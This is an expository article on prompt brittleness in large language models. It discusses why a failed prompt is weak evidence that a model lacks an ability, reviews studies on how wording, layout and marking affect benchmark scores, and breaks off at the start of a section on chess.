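# Prompt Brittleness in Large Language Models: When Failing to Find a Working Prompt Shows a Limit

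## Why success and failure under a prompt are different kinds of evidence

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text one small piece at a time. The prompt is the text someone gives the model before it answers, including any instructions and examples as well as the question. Prompt brittleness means that a model's results change greatly when the prompt changes but the task stays the same. For example, a model may fail at a problem worded one way and solve the same problem worded another way.

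Prompt brittleness makes it hard to find out what a model can do. This matters, for example, to a company deciding whether to hand the model its bookkeeping, or to a regulator assessing whether it can help someone make a pathogen. When the model succeeds, the tester has seen it do the task, but when it fails, the tester may have learned only that one prompt did not work. Testers still have to decide at some point whether repeated failures mean that the model lacks the ability.

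### From prompt to answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A small program, the tokenizer, cuts the prompt into these before the model does anything. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, lay out the steps that follow. At the core of the model is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula, usually the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the probability that it comes next is

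$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the tester or the developer chooses. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest score, and a high one spreads it out. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. Sampling means drawing the answer at random from these probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

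Sampling alone can produce a failure. Suppose a model asked "What is 23 + 34?" gives 57 a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over wrong numbers. A tester who samples once has a 40% chance of seeing a mistake, while one who always takes the most likely answer sees 57 every time. If 57 instead has a probability of 0.3 and 67 has 0.4, taking the most likely answer fails every time, but sampling gives the right answer 30% of the time.

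A less obvious cause of failure is how developers train these models. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares the first and most expensive stage of training to autocomplete: the network reads a text word by word and adjusts itself to give more probability to the word that actually came next. After this stage alone, a model continues the text of its instructions instead of following them. To get a translation, a user writes something like "The translation of 'cat' in French is" and lets the model finish the sentence. But the most likely continuation of a text need not be the best answer to a question in it. A page with one exam question may continue with a second question instead of an answer. Given code with small bugs, the model tends to add more small bugs, even where it would write correct code after a correct beginning.

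Developers therefore train their models further to follow instructions. This helps, but Bowman describes the result as grafted onto the model with imperfect tools. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, found that what a request asks for can still change a model's verdict. In 4,860 calls, they gave 12 models designs for beams and spinning disks whose loads or speeds were a known percentage above or below the point of failure. A model could recognize an impossible design when asked only whether it was feasible, then accept the same design and report it as "solved" when asked for a full engineering answer. Three of the models accepted beams loaded 10 to 30% past collapse, although they calculated the limit precisely in separate questions. A tester who had used only the full request would have concluded that these models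 cannot tell a possible beam from an impossible one.

### One working prompt against all prompts

People noticed the problem as soon as they had a model that took its tasks from the prompt, which was GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020. arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post comparing the story openings that came from four slightly different prompts, observed that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. On 17 July 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen wrote a sentence that people still repeat, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that most of the time when GPT-3 had seemed to fail, "the failure was mine", because a prompt and settings that worked eventually turned up.

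One working prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot means showing that every prompt fails. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different prompts of just twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) conclude that years of research have produced no way to guarantee that a given prompt is optimal for a task. They cite an experiment in which special prompting and a code interpreter together raised GPT-4's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 53.9% to 84.3%. The interpreter accounts for some of that gain, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but the first score was clearly not the limit. They argue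 that neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights) can rigorously establish that a model lacks an ability. They list as an open question how to prove this without testing the model on every possible input.

Gwern's sentence overstates what success shows, though. Bowman warns that somebody may have picked out a single good answer for a demonstration, or the model may have memorised it from its training data. Harding and Sharadin make the point with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of giving any answer that a real model gives, but nobody would conclude from this that it can do arithmetic. They also cite a finding by Kıcıman and colleagues that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions, so its right answers on that set were weak evidence of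 causal reasoning.

So "it can" has to mean that some prompt works reliably, on questions the model has not met before. Write $S(p,q)$ for the chance that prompt $p$ brings a right answer to question $q$, and $\delta$ for the success rate that counts as reliable. Then the two claims are

$$\text{can: } \exists p\;\; \mathbb{E}_q[S(p,q)] \ge \delta \qquad\qquad \text{cannot: } \forall p\;\; \mathbb{E}_q[S(p,q)] < \delta$$

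A tester can meet the stricter standard for success by running a batch of fresh questions. A claim that the model can't do the task still covers every possible prompt, however many questions the tester adds. Bowman reaches roughly the same conclusion, that a good result on a well-designed test is much more reliable than a bad one, partly because a model given the right prompt often does consistently well across instances of the task.

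A single failed question is even weaker evidence than a failed prompt. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model may fail one question because the generation went wrong by accident, the question was ambiguous, or the software that extracts the answer misread it. It recommends looking for a weakness that recurs across a group of similar questions before diagnosing anything.

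### Four meanings of "the model cannot do this"

Two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model can add, because "can" doesn't specify the conditions. Anwar and colleagues found that researchers have no agreed definition of a capability, and they expect the literature to contain many apparent contradictions that come only from people using the term differently. It is safest to define a capability as what a model can do under a stated set of prompts, tools and effort. Four such sets of conditions are in common use, but people mostly leave them unstated.

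Harding and Sharadin's example, the sum 23 + 34, can show how success and failure under a prompt differ as evidence. Current models add two-digit numbers easily, so this illustration uses an imaginary weak model. When a user types "What is 23 + 34?" or any similar question, the model gets one sum in five right, and the rest of the time it mostly writes more questions. It does well with one kind of prompt, which includes a few worked examples (a few-shot prompt) and puts spaces between the digits. With that prompt, it gets 95 out of 100 new sums right. For this illustration, 90% accuracy counts as being able to add.

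On one reading, a model can add if any prompt at all gets it to give the right answer. The prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" does this. That prompt works for only one sum, but Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function from questions to inputs, so the function could do each sum itself and write the result into the prompt. The model would then be right every time without adding anything. On this reading, any model that can copy can do almost any task whose answer fits in a prompt. Saying that a model "cannot" do a task would mean that no prompt at all works, which is nearly always false and hardly ever what people mean.

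A more natural reading is that the model fails under any prompt that does not give the answer away. Harding and Sharadin's test for this is that the answer should change when something that matters to the task changes, and not otherwise. If 23 is replaced with 24 in the "output 57" prompt, the model still writes 57, so it wasn't adding. They also consider a prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60, which may produce 57 by luck, but its answer can change when "+" becomes "plus". The prompt with the spaced digits passes both parts of the test, so the imaginary model can add in this sense too, and could do so before anyone found that prompt.

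It isn't always clear what counts as giving the answer away. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add and that learns to multiply from a long prompt explaining, with demonstrations, how to build multiplication out of additions. The prompt contains the method but not the answer, and they leave open whether it revealed an ability or taught one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that definition multiplication was latent, which seems doubtful when the prompt explains the whole method.

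Failing to find a working prompt can show a limit if the claim covers only prompts found with a stated effort. Suppose a tester writes 20 prompts, tries each on 50 sums, never thinks of spacing the digits, and reaches 60% at best. At that effort, the model cannot add. A second tester writes 200 prompts, thinks of spacing the digits, and reports that the model can add. The two reports are consistent, provided that both testers say how hard they tried. Both are doing elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of, and this takes computing as well as ideas. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines tasks as practically impossible or reliably solvable according to the model's probability of success within a limit on computation, with a threshold close to zero for the first and a higher one for the second. The effort that a tester states should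 also be the effort that went in. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of invented languages, planned three wordings for each rule it tested, but reports that for one rule two of the three were identical by mistake.

The last of the four meanings is that of ordinary use, where someone who asks a plain addition question and gets a wrong answer four times in five reasonably concludes that the model can't add. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (2025) took this view of a mathematics problem and gave every model a single attempt. It argued that if getting a proof takes many attempts and some way of choosing among them, that is a different system from the user's point of view. This is a fair standard for a product, but a single attempt is weak evidence of whether a model meets it, since a model that succeeds 60% of the time still fails two first attempts in five. The formal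 definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* is close to this meaning but requires more evidence. It counts a capability as present if average performance over many questions and many prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording, so one excellent prompt among a hundred bad ones would not be enough. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, by contrast, treats how often an ability shows, and in what conditions, as logically secondary to whether it exists at all.

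The imaginary model can do the task if any prompt is allowed, and also if the prompt may not give the answer away. Whether a tester finds a working prompt depends on how hard they search, and the model fails in ordinary use. A weaker model that could only copy would succeed only in the first of these four senses. Failure in an earlier sense implies failure in the later ones. If no prompt works at all, then no prompt works without giving the answer away, and neither a tester nor an ordinary user will find one. Failure in a later sense doesn't imply failure in an earlier one, but people often argue as if it did, concluding from a few wrong answers in a chat window that such models can never do the task.

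### The worry that no limit could ever be tested

A critic who has tried fifty prompts without success may report that a model cannot do some task. The model's defender can reply that the prompts were bad, and he can give the same reply after she tries five hundred. Nothing she tries will force him to give it up, even if the model really lacks the ability. He could have said the same of OpenAI's original GPT, which, as Bowman notes, could not generally produce coherent text. Because the reply is available whether or not the model has the ability, it is not evidence either way.

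The critic has a point, because a single good prompt would refute her claim, while no finite number of failures can refute the claim that some prompt would work. Someone who blames the prompt without producing a better one is therefore making a claim that can't be tested. This objection doesn't apply to Gwern in the cases where a working prompt turned up. By his own account, those were most of the failures but not all, and the rest could be due to prompts nobody found or to things GPT-3 couldn't do. Bowman, who did as much as anyone to spread the warning about failures, also held in 2023 that many sound results showed models failing under good-faith attempts to get the best from them, sometimes at things as simple as handling negation.

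Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability partly solves this problem, because it lets some failures count as evidence that a model can't do a task. They propose that a model is able to do a task if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By trying, they mean only that the model's output is best explained as aimed at that task, as judged by tests like the swapped numbers. Suppose the imaginary model answered 47 to 23 + 34 and 48 to 24 + 34, however the tester phrased the question. Its answers would depend on the numbers and not on the phrasing, but they would be wrong. Such a failure would be hard to blame on a misunderstanding of the request, and it would be much stronger evidence about the model's arithmetic than a reply that continued with more exam questions.

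Under Harding and Sharadin's proposal, an evaluator discards every output that doesn't look like trying, so a generous evaluator could discard nearly all the failures. To guard against this, they want evaluators to register the test for trying in advance and to be wary when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Their procedure also has the evaluator test several sets of conditions and declare the model unable if none of them worked, although their definition covers any set at all. The evaluator is then again generalizing from the prompts somebody tried to all possible prompts.

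Testers who report how many prompts they tried don't have to claim that no working prompt exists. They can say, for example, that they tried two hundred prompts on fifty sums each and none scored above 90%. Another tester can repeat that test and show the claim to be false. But the claim may be narrower than the one people need. Someone deciding whether to release a model that might help make a pathogen wants to know what all its future users will get out of it, and together they will try far more than two hundred prompts.

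## How much results change with wording and layout, and whether that counts against the ability

Researchers report that changing a prompt's wording or layout can shift a model's score by anything from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points, so a tester can't assume that a handful of prompts is enough. Much of the disagreement is due to which part of the prompt they changed and how they marked the answers, though the choice of model matters too.

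### Rewriting the question

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) rewrote standard test questions without changing the right answers. They put in typos, split or merged words and added stray spaces. They padded the beginning and end of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or newlines, or added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. A language model checked a sample of every kind of rewrite, and three human experts checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the rewrite kept everything needed to answer.

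The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost with the most damaging rewrite of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone can download the others, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. The number in their names is their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model.

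| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model, and the smallest Llama lost about 21 points to padding. These losses come from the worst rewrite of each kind, so a typical rewrite does less damage. Combining two rewrites can do much more damage, and some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's score by up to 45% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its results probably understate its ability. Paraphrases barely affected the downloadable models, but Romanou and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o made the questions easier by tidying them.

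They also wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from hard questions and how much from unlucky wordings. Suppose the model gets question $i$ right under a share $r_i$ of the rewrites. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(r_i)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[r_i(1-r_i)\right]}_{\text{wording}}$$

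A question adds the most to the wording term when the model gets it right on half of the rewrites, and nothing when the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. Wording accounted for roughly half of the total in most of the downloadable models and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

Half of the variance can come from wording even when wording affects only a small part of the score. For example, if a model gets 80 questions in 100 right under every rewrite, 10 wrong under every rewrite, and 10 right half of the time, wording accounts for 20% of its variance. A better model gets 96 right under every rewrite and the other 4 right half of the time. Wording matters for fewer of its questions but accounts for 51% of its variance, because there is little other variation. Romanou and colleagues similarly say that wording dominates on MMLU because many models have reached about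 the same level there and now differ mainly in how well they cope with messy input.

The wording share is also an upper bound, because each rewritten question was run only once and some of the variation attributed to wording may come from random sampling. But wording can also change results when sampling has little effect. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same genetic data several times and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes. Some models returned nearly the same list each time they got the same prompt, but quite a different list when the request was worded slightly differently.

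### Whether the rewrite means the same thing

It is hard to reword a question without changing what it asks. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced medical terms with synonyms and reordered sentences in questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Synonyms mostly had little effect on the models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, but reordering often made them fail. In one case, a model correctly diagnosed a 72-year-old smoker with wheezing and a barrel chest as having chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but after the reordering it chose pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs).

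A change like that would be alarming in a clinic, but some answers may have changed because the new word changed the question. The software chose synonyms by measuring how similar words are, and one of Alkaeed's own examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). The models were also old by 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the ones a hospital would use now.

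The same problem affects an example from Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. Llama 3.1 correctly answered Khartoum when asked in which city the Blue and White Niles meet. When asked for the "geographical location" instead, it answered "Sudan's confluence", which they counted as a failure. The answer is unhelpful, but the new question no longer required naming a city.

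### Changing only the layout

Changes of layout avoid this problem. In a few-shot prompt, for example, using a comma instead of a semicolon to separate the worked examples doesn't change what the question means. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Google's Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the character, they could put any of the three models in first place.

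GPT-4o did even worse, scoring 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?", not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its average over all 30 characters was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark alone accounted for more than half of the variance. Most separators worked fairly well, but a tester who chose the question mark would have concluded that GPT-4o had almost none of the knowledge being tested.

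On a test of common sense, the gap was larger for Llama 3.1 70B (40 points) than for the 8B version (29.1 points). Stating in the prompt which character separated the examples helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU by 14.2 points. This suggests that some of the lost points came from difficulty identifying where one example ended and the next began, rather than from missing knowledge.

Su and colleagues were building on what is still the best-known demonstration of the effect, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar for prompt layouts, in which a layout is a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can vary the separators, spaces, capital letters and option numbering, but not the words, and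 its rules exclude combinations that no person would write. Sclar and colleagues drew ten layouts at random for each of 53 tasks and kept the worked examples and their order the same.

One task was to sort short passages by whether they concerned a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Here is a question in two of the layouts, with an invented passage:

```
passage:The new nurse was gentle with everyone.
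 answer:
```

```
passage The new nurse was gentle with everyone.
 answer
```

Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Guessing evenly among the four types would give about 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain the 4.3%. The colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers, for instance by making it give the same rare type for nearly every passage.

The median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points, across several models and numbers of worked examples. The figure people usually cite, 76 points, is the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B, and few tasks had a gap that large. More worked examples, larger models and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

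Sclar and colleagues used Thompson sampling to explore more layouts without testing each one on every question. The method tries every layout on a few questions, then uses most of the remaining questions to test the layouts that look best so far. They ran it once to find the best layout and again to find the worst. Across 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points between the best and worst layouts, and its largest gap was 56 points. For LLaMA-2-70B, the median was 17.1 points, and a quarter of the tasks had gaps of more than 29 points.

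No layout was good for every model, and a layout's performance on one model only weakly predicted its performance on another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, another layout reversed their order by at least two points about 14% of the time. A tester also could not find a good layout by improving a bad one step by step. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy rose twice or fell twice about a third of the time, which is what chance would give.

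### Spread, average and consistency

These studies don't all measure the same thing. Let $A(p)$ be the model's accuracy under prompt $p$, averaged over the questions. Sclar and colleagues report the spread,

$$\text{spread}=\max_p A(p)-\min_p A(p)$$

which answers the question of how far wrong a tester could go by picking one prompt and trusting the result. It depends heavily on how many prompts the tester tries, because another prompt can widen the gap but never narrow it. Going from ten layouts to twenty would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of their tasks.

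The average of $A(p)$ over many prompts measures how well the model will do for people who don't word their prompts carefully. Researchers can estimate this average, and the rest of the distribution, from a sample of prompts. The best score, $\max_p A(p)$, matters most for judging whether the model can do the task at all.

Consistency is the share of questions on which the result stays the same under every prompt. It helps users judge whether to trust an answer that might have come out differently under another prompt. A model can have no spread in its scores and still be completely inconsistent. Suppose it gets only questions 1 to 50 of a 100-question test right under one prompt, and only questions 51 to 100 right under another. It scores 50% both times, but the result changes on every question.

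All of these measures are noisy when there are few questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tried three prompts on the 77 questions of an American law school admission test. An 8B version of Llama, trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1%, a spread of 17 points. On 1,037 questions from earlier tests, the same three prompts gave 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, a spread of 1.5 points.

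### When the marking is at fault

A model can also lose points for giving the right answer in a form that the marking software doesn't recognize. In one of Alkaeed's examples, the prompt asked for a reply with two labelled parts, "answer" and "explanation". With the synonyms in the prompt, the model still gave the right diagnosis but labelled it "My answer is". Software that looks for the label "answer" would mark this wrong.

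Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported brittleness is of this kind. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 differently worded templates for each set, and compared two ways of marking. The traditional way either searches the reply for an answer in a fixed format or ignores the reply and checks which option the model gives the highest probability. The probability check can go wrong if the model would have begun its reply with "The answer is" rather than a letter. The other way gives a second language model, the judge, the question, the correct answer and the reply, and has it decide whether the reply matches the correct answer.

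With traditional marking, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The reported range of 17 points for the judge's results can't be right, since 12 scores with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 2.5 points.) The models' ranking also became much steadier. On a set of mathematics problems, where the traditional software could recognize different ways of writing the same expression, both kinds of marking gave equally steady scores. So the instability comes from rigid marking, and careful software can avoid it without a judge.

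Hua and colleagues then had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. They present the results as support for their argument, but only 73% of the questions got the same grade under every template. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model was right. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, this happened on nearly half the questions. The template changed whether Gemma-2 was right on 14% of the school science questions, even though its overall score on that set barely moved, so the changes in each direction must have cancelled out. The study shows that overall scores are steadier than people thought, but it is much weaker evidence that individual answers are.

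Hua and colleagues' solution also adds another model, the judge, which has its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers must measure how wording affects a judge rather than assume that it has no effect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did so on a small scale, using two equivalent sets of instructions for judges that choose the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better response is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. Hua and colleagues' judges had the known answer, agreed closely with the human graders and gave nearly the same results when a different model did the judging.

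Some of the 2023 results may well shrink under better marking, because Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticize. Marking is less likely to explain why typos hurt performance in Brittlebench, since a misspelt word in the question is unlikely to make a model write its answer in a different form.

### Whether newer models are steadier

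The evidence from before 2025 doesn't suggest that larger models are much less sensitive to prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), an overview of this research, cites a finding that variation across prompts grew slightly from the 7B to the 70B version of Llama 2's chat model, even as the average score rose. It concludes that training models to follow instructions raises scores but leaves sensitivity largely unchanged. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) used a different measure, based on how parts of the input combine to affect the output, and found that instruction-trained models were less sensitive. It also found that sensitivity fell sharply when the prompt contained one worked example instead of none.

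Ku's results for stronger models are more encouraging. One of the three prompts contained only the question, another assigned the role of an expert tutor with a detailed method, and the third required a single letter and nothing else. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.8% on the 1,037 questions with all three prompts. Scores that high leave little room for variation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the study's two small models scored around 60% and also varied by less than two points. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) used four equivalent prompts in different styles of clinical writing. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement across prompts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 and GPT-5 scored 0.95. Weaker downloadable models often changed their predictions.

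GPT-5 looks steady here but loses nine points to typos in Brittlebench. Ku let it reason at length, and Romanou and colleagues did not, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out a chain of thought, its average loss to typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A more important difference may be that Ku changed the instructions around an intact question, while the typos damaged the question itself. The wording of instructions now seems to affect strong models fairly little, but they still do worse when the question contains errors. All of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

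### Can a model do what it does only in some wordings?

Can a model sort passages if it gets 82.6% of them right without colons and 4.3% with them?

One view is that the model can do the task, because it did so when given a fair prompt. This relies on a distinction between competence and performance that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. They treat the prompt as a condition of the test, like the lighting. On this view, the 4.3% result is due to the colons in the prompt and doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

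The best evidence for this view comes from a comparison with child psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 downloadable models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

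In one experiment, models had to predict the last word of a passage. One example describes a breakfast outdoors where the water is so good that it almost makes up for the lack of coffee. The researchers first measured the probability the model gave to "coffee" as the next word. Then they put the passage inside a question that asked which word was most likely to come next, and measured the probability again. The correct word's probability was generally lower with the question, which the model had to understand in addition to the passage. The gap was larger in small models. In one model tracked through training, the direct probability levelled off early while the probability after a question kept rising. For part of training, then, a tester who relied on the question would have missed much of the model's ability to predict the word.

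Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they compared choosing an answer with writing one, but I think that comparison is weaker evidence. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost \$13 together, and the chair costs \$10 more than the coat. The coat costs \$1.50, though \$3 is the tempting answer. A model that knows nothing will favour \$1.50 over \$3 about half the time, but it will almost never write \$1.50 when it has to produce its own answer. Weak models could therefore show a gap without any hidden ability. The word-prediction experiment doesn't have this flaw, because it measures the probability of the same word both times.

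So a demanding prompt can hide an ability, especially in weaker models. But anyone who accepts any success under a fair prompt as evidence of the ability must also rule out success for the wrong reason. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, a Google language model that did very well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as checking whether the two sentences shared words. It did much worse on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

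Others would say that a model has an ability only if it succeeds reliably across paraphrases. Psychologists hold their tests to a similar standard, which Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls parallel-forms reliability. It means that equivalent versions of a questionnaire should give the same result. Lin describes GPT models that seemed to have humanlike moral preferences, such as saving more lives, but many of these preferences reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". There is no right answer here that could show which labels brought out the real preference, so without consistency there is no reason to credit the model with one.

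For tasks with right answers, demanding consistency across prompts can lead to absurd conclusions. GPT-4o would not count as knowing any law or chemistry because it fails when question marks separate the examples, a layout hardly anyone would use. Any consistency standard has to specify which paraphrases count, and the sensible choice depends on the purpose. Harding and Sharadin suggest holding fixed whatever users can't change and varying the rest. Failure under other wordings doesn't matter in a customer service program where the company writes the prompt and people choose from a menu, but it matters a great deal in an open chat window, where users write the prompts, typos included.

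Harding and Sharadin's own account is the conditional one from the previous section, which counts only the answers on which the model "tries". In the colon example, the model's wrong answers don't count against the ability if it answers "religion" whatever the passage is about, but they do if its answers change with the passage.

Brittleness is a problem for this account, however. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying requires a model's answer to stay the same under irrelevant changes, such as a rephrased question. But they also let testers vary the phrasing to find conditions in which the model succeeds. If removing the colons is a change of conditions, the model can do the task, since it succeeds in the better layout. If it is an irrelevant change, many of the model's answers change when they shouldn't, and even the correct ones no longer count as trying. On that second reading, nearly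 half of the GPQA questions in Hua and colleagues' human check would be excluded from the test, whether the model answered them correctly or not.

Harding and Sharadin don't insist on this test, and allow that a researcher may have to look inside the model to see what it is doing. They also consider only irrelevant changes that could occur when the model is used, which helps when that use is known. A tester who wants to judge the ability from behaviour alone has to decide beforehand which changes of wording create new conditions and which repeat the same question. Otherwise, the tester could take the same results to mean either that the model has the ability or that there was nothing to test.

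## Reported inabilities that a different prompt overturned

Several times since 2020, someone has reported that a language model can't do a task, and someone else has then got it done with a different prompt. The second prompt may have revealed an ability the model already had, by making clear what the tester wanted or by getting the model to do more work. Or it may have contained the work the model was supposed to do, in which case the first tester may still have been right about the model. The model, tools or computing time often change too, which makes it hard to tell what the prompt contributed.

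### Nonsense questions

In 2020 Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 a Turing test and found that it handled simple factual questions well but answered absurd ones just as readily. It answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. The model seemed unable to tell sense from nonsense.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the problem was the text before the questions. GPT-3 was continuing a conversation between a person and an AI, and nothing in the text suggested that this AI would object to a question. Cammarata added an introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then output "yo be real" when asked about the bonks.

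*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a blog post about this exchange, gives the probabilities for the first word of that reply. GPT-3 assigned 36% to "yo" and 17.5% to "A", which led to the answer "A quoit has two bonks." The blogger had set the temperature to zero. With sampling, GPT-3 would have started with a different word almost two-thirds of the time, and the new prompt might also have seemed to fail.

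Cammarata hadn't tried many prompts and said he might have been lucky, so the post includes a test of the idea on more questions. The prompt had 13 worked examples, five of them nonsense. GPT-3 correctly classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The score on sensible questions matters because a model that said "yo be real" to everything would get all 15 nonsense questions right. GPT-3 could also distinguish between similar questions, answering "yo be real" when asked how many kidneys a pencil has and "two" when asked about a cow. The only nonsense question it misclassified was about the volume of a square, which people sometimes ask in earnest.

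The 29 include one question that GPT-3 got right only after the prompt changed. It first classified "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense, so the blogger added two sensible ones, about changing a tire and about radios, and GPT-3 then answered properly. This is a reasonable way to look for a working prompt, but a fair test of that prompt needs held-out instances, meaning questions that nobody used while choosing it.

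The post also includes a harder set of questions, which are not counted in its total. For these, some of the nonsense examples were rewritten as sensible questions with similar wording. "How do you sporkle a morgle?" became "How do you spackle a wall?", and GPT-3 called that nonsense too. It also rejected three questions about rainbows in Hawaii, apparently because one of the examples was about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen on rainbows. It accepted only two of the eight rewritten questions, so to some extent it was reacting to particular words in the examples.

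The computer scientist Ernest Davis had a related suspicion that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, largely regardless of whether they made sense. Davis (2022) added a third permitted answer, "I don't know", for questions that made sense but were too hard. GPT-3 still answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, a strange but clear question. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and again when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. But it answered "I don't know" when asked the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "yo be real" when asked the name of his pet lobster, which is about what a person would do. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

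Cammarata's introduction cued GPT-3 to tell the questions apart but contained nothing about quoits or pencils, so whatever GPT-3 used to do so must have come from the model or from the handful of examples. This is enough to refute the claim that GPT-3 treats sense and nonsense alike. But GPT-3 could only roughly tell which questions were odd, and shared words easily misled it. Taking 14 out of 15 as proof that it understood what makes a question meaningful would be the opposite mistake to the one Lacker's readers made.

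### Chess

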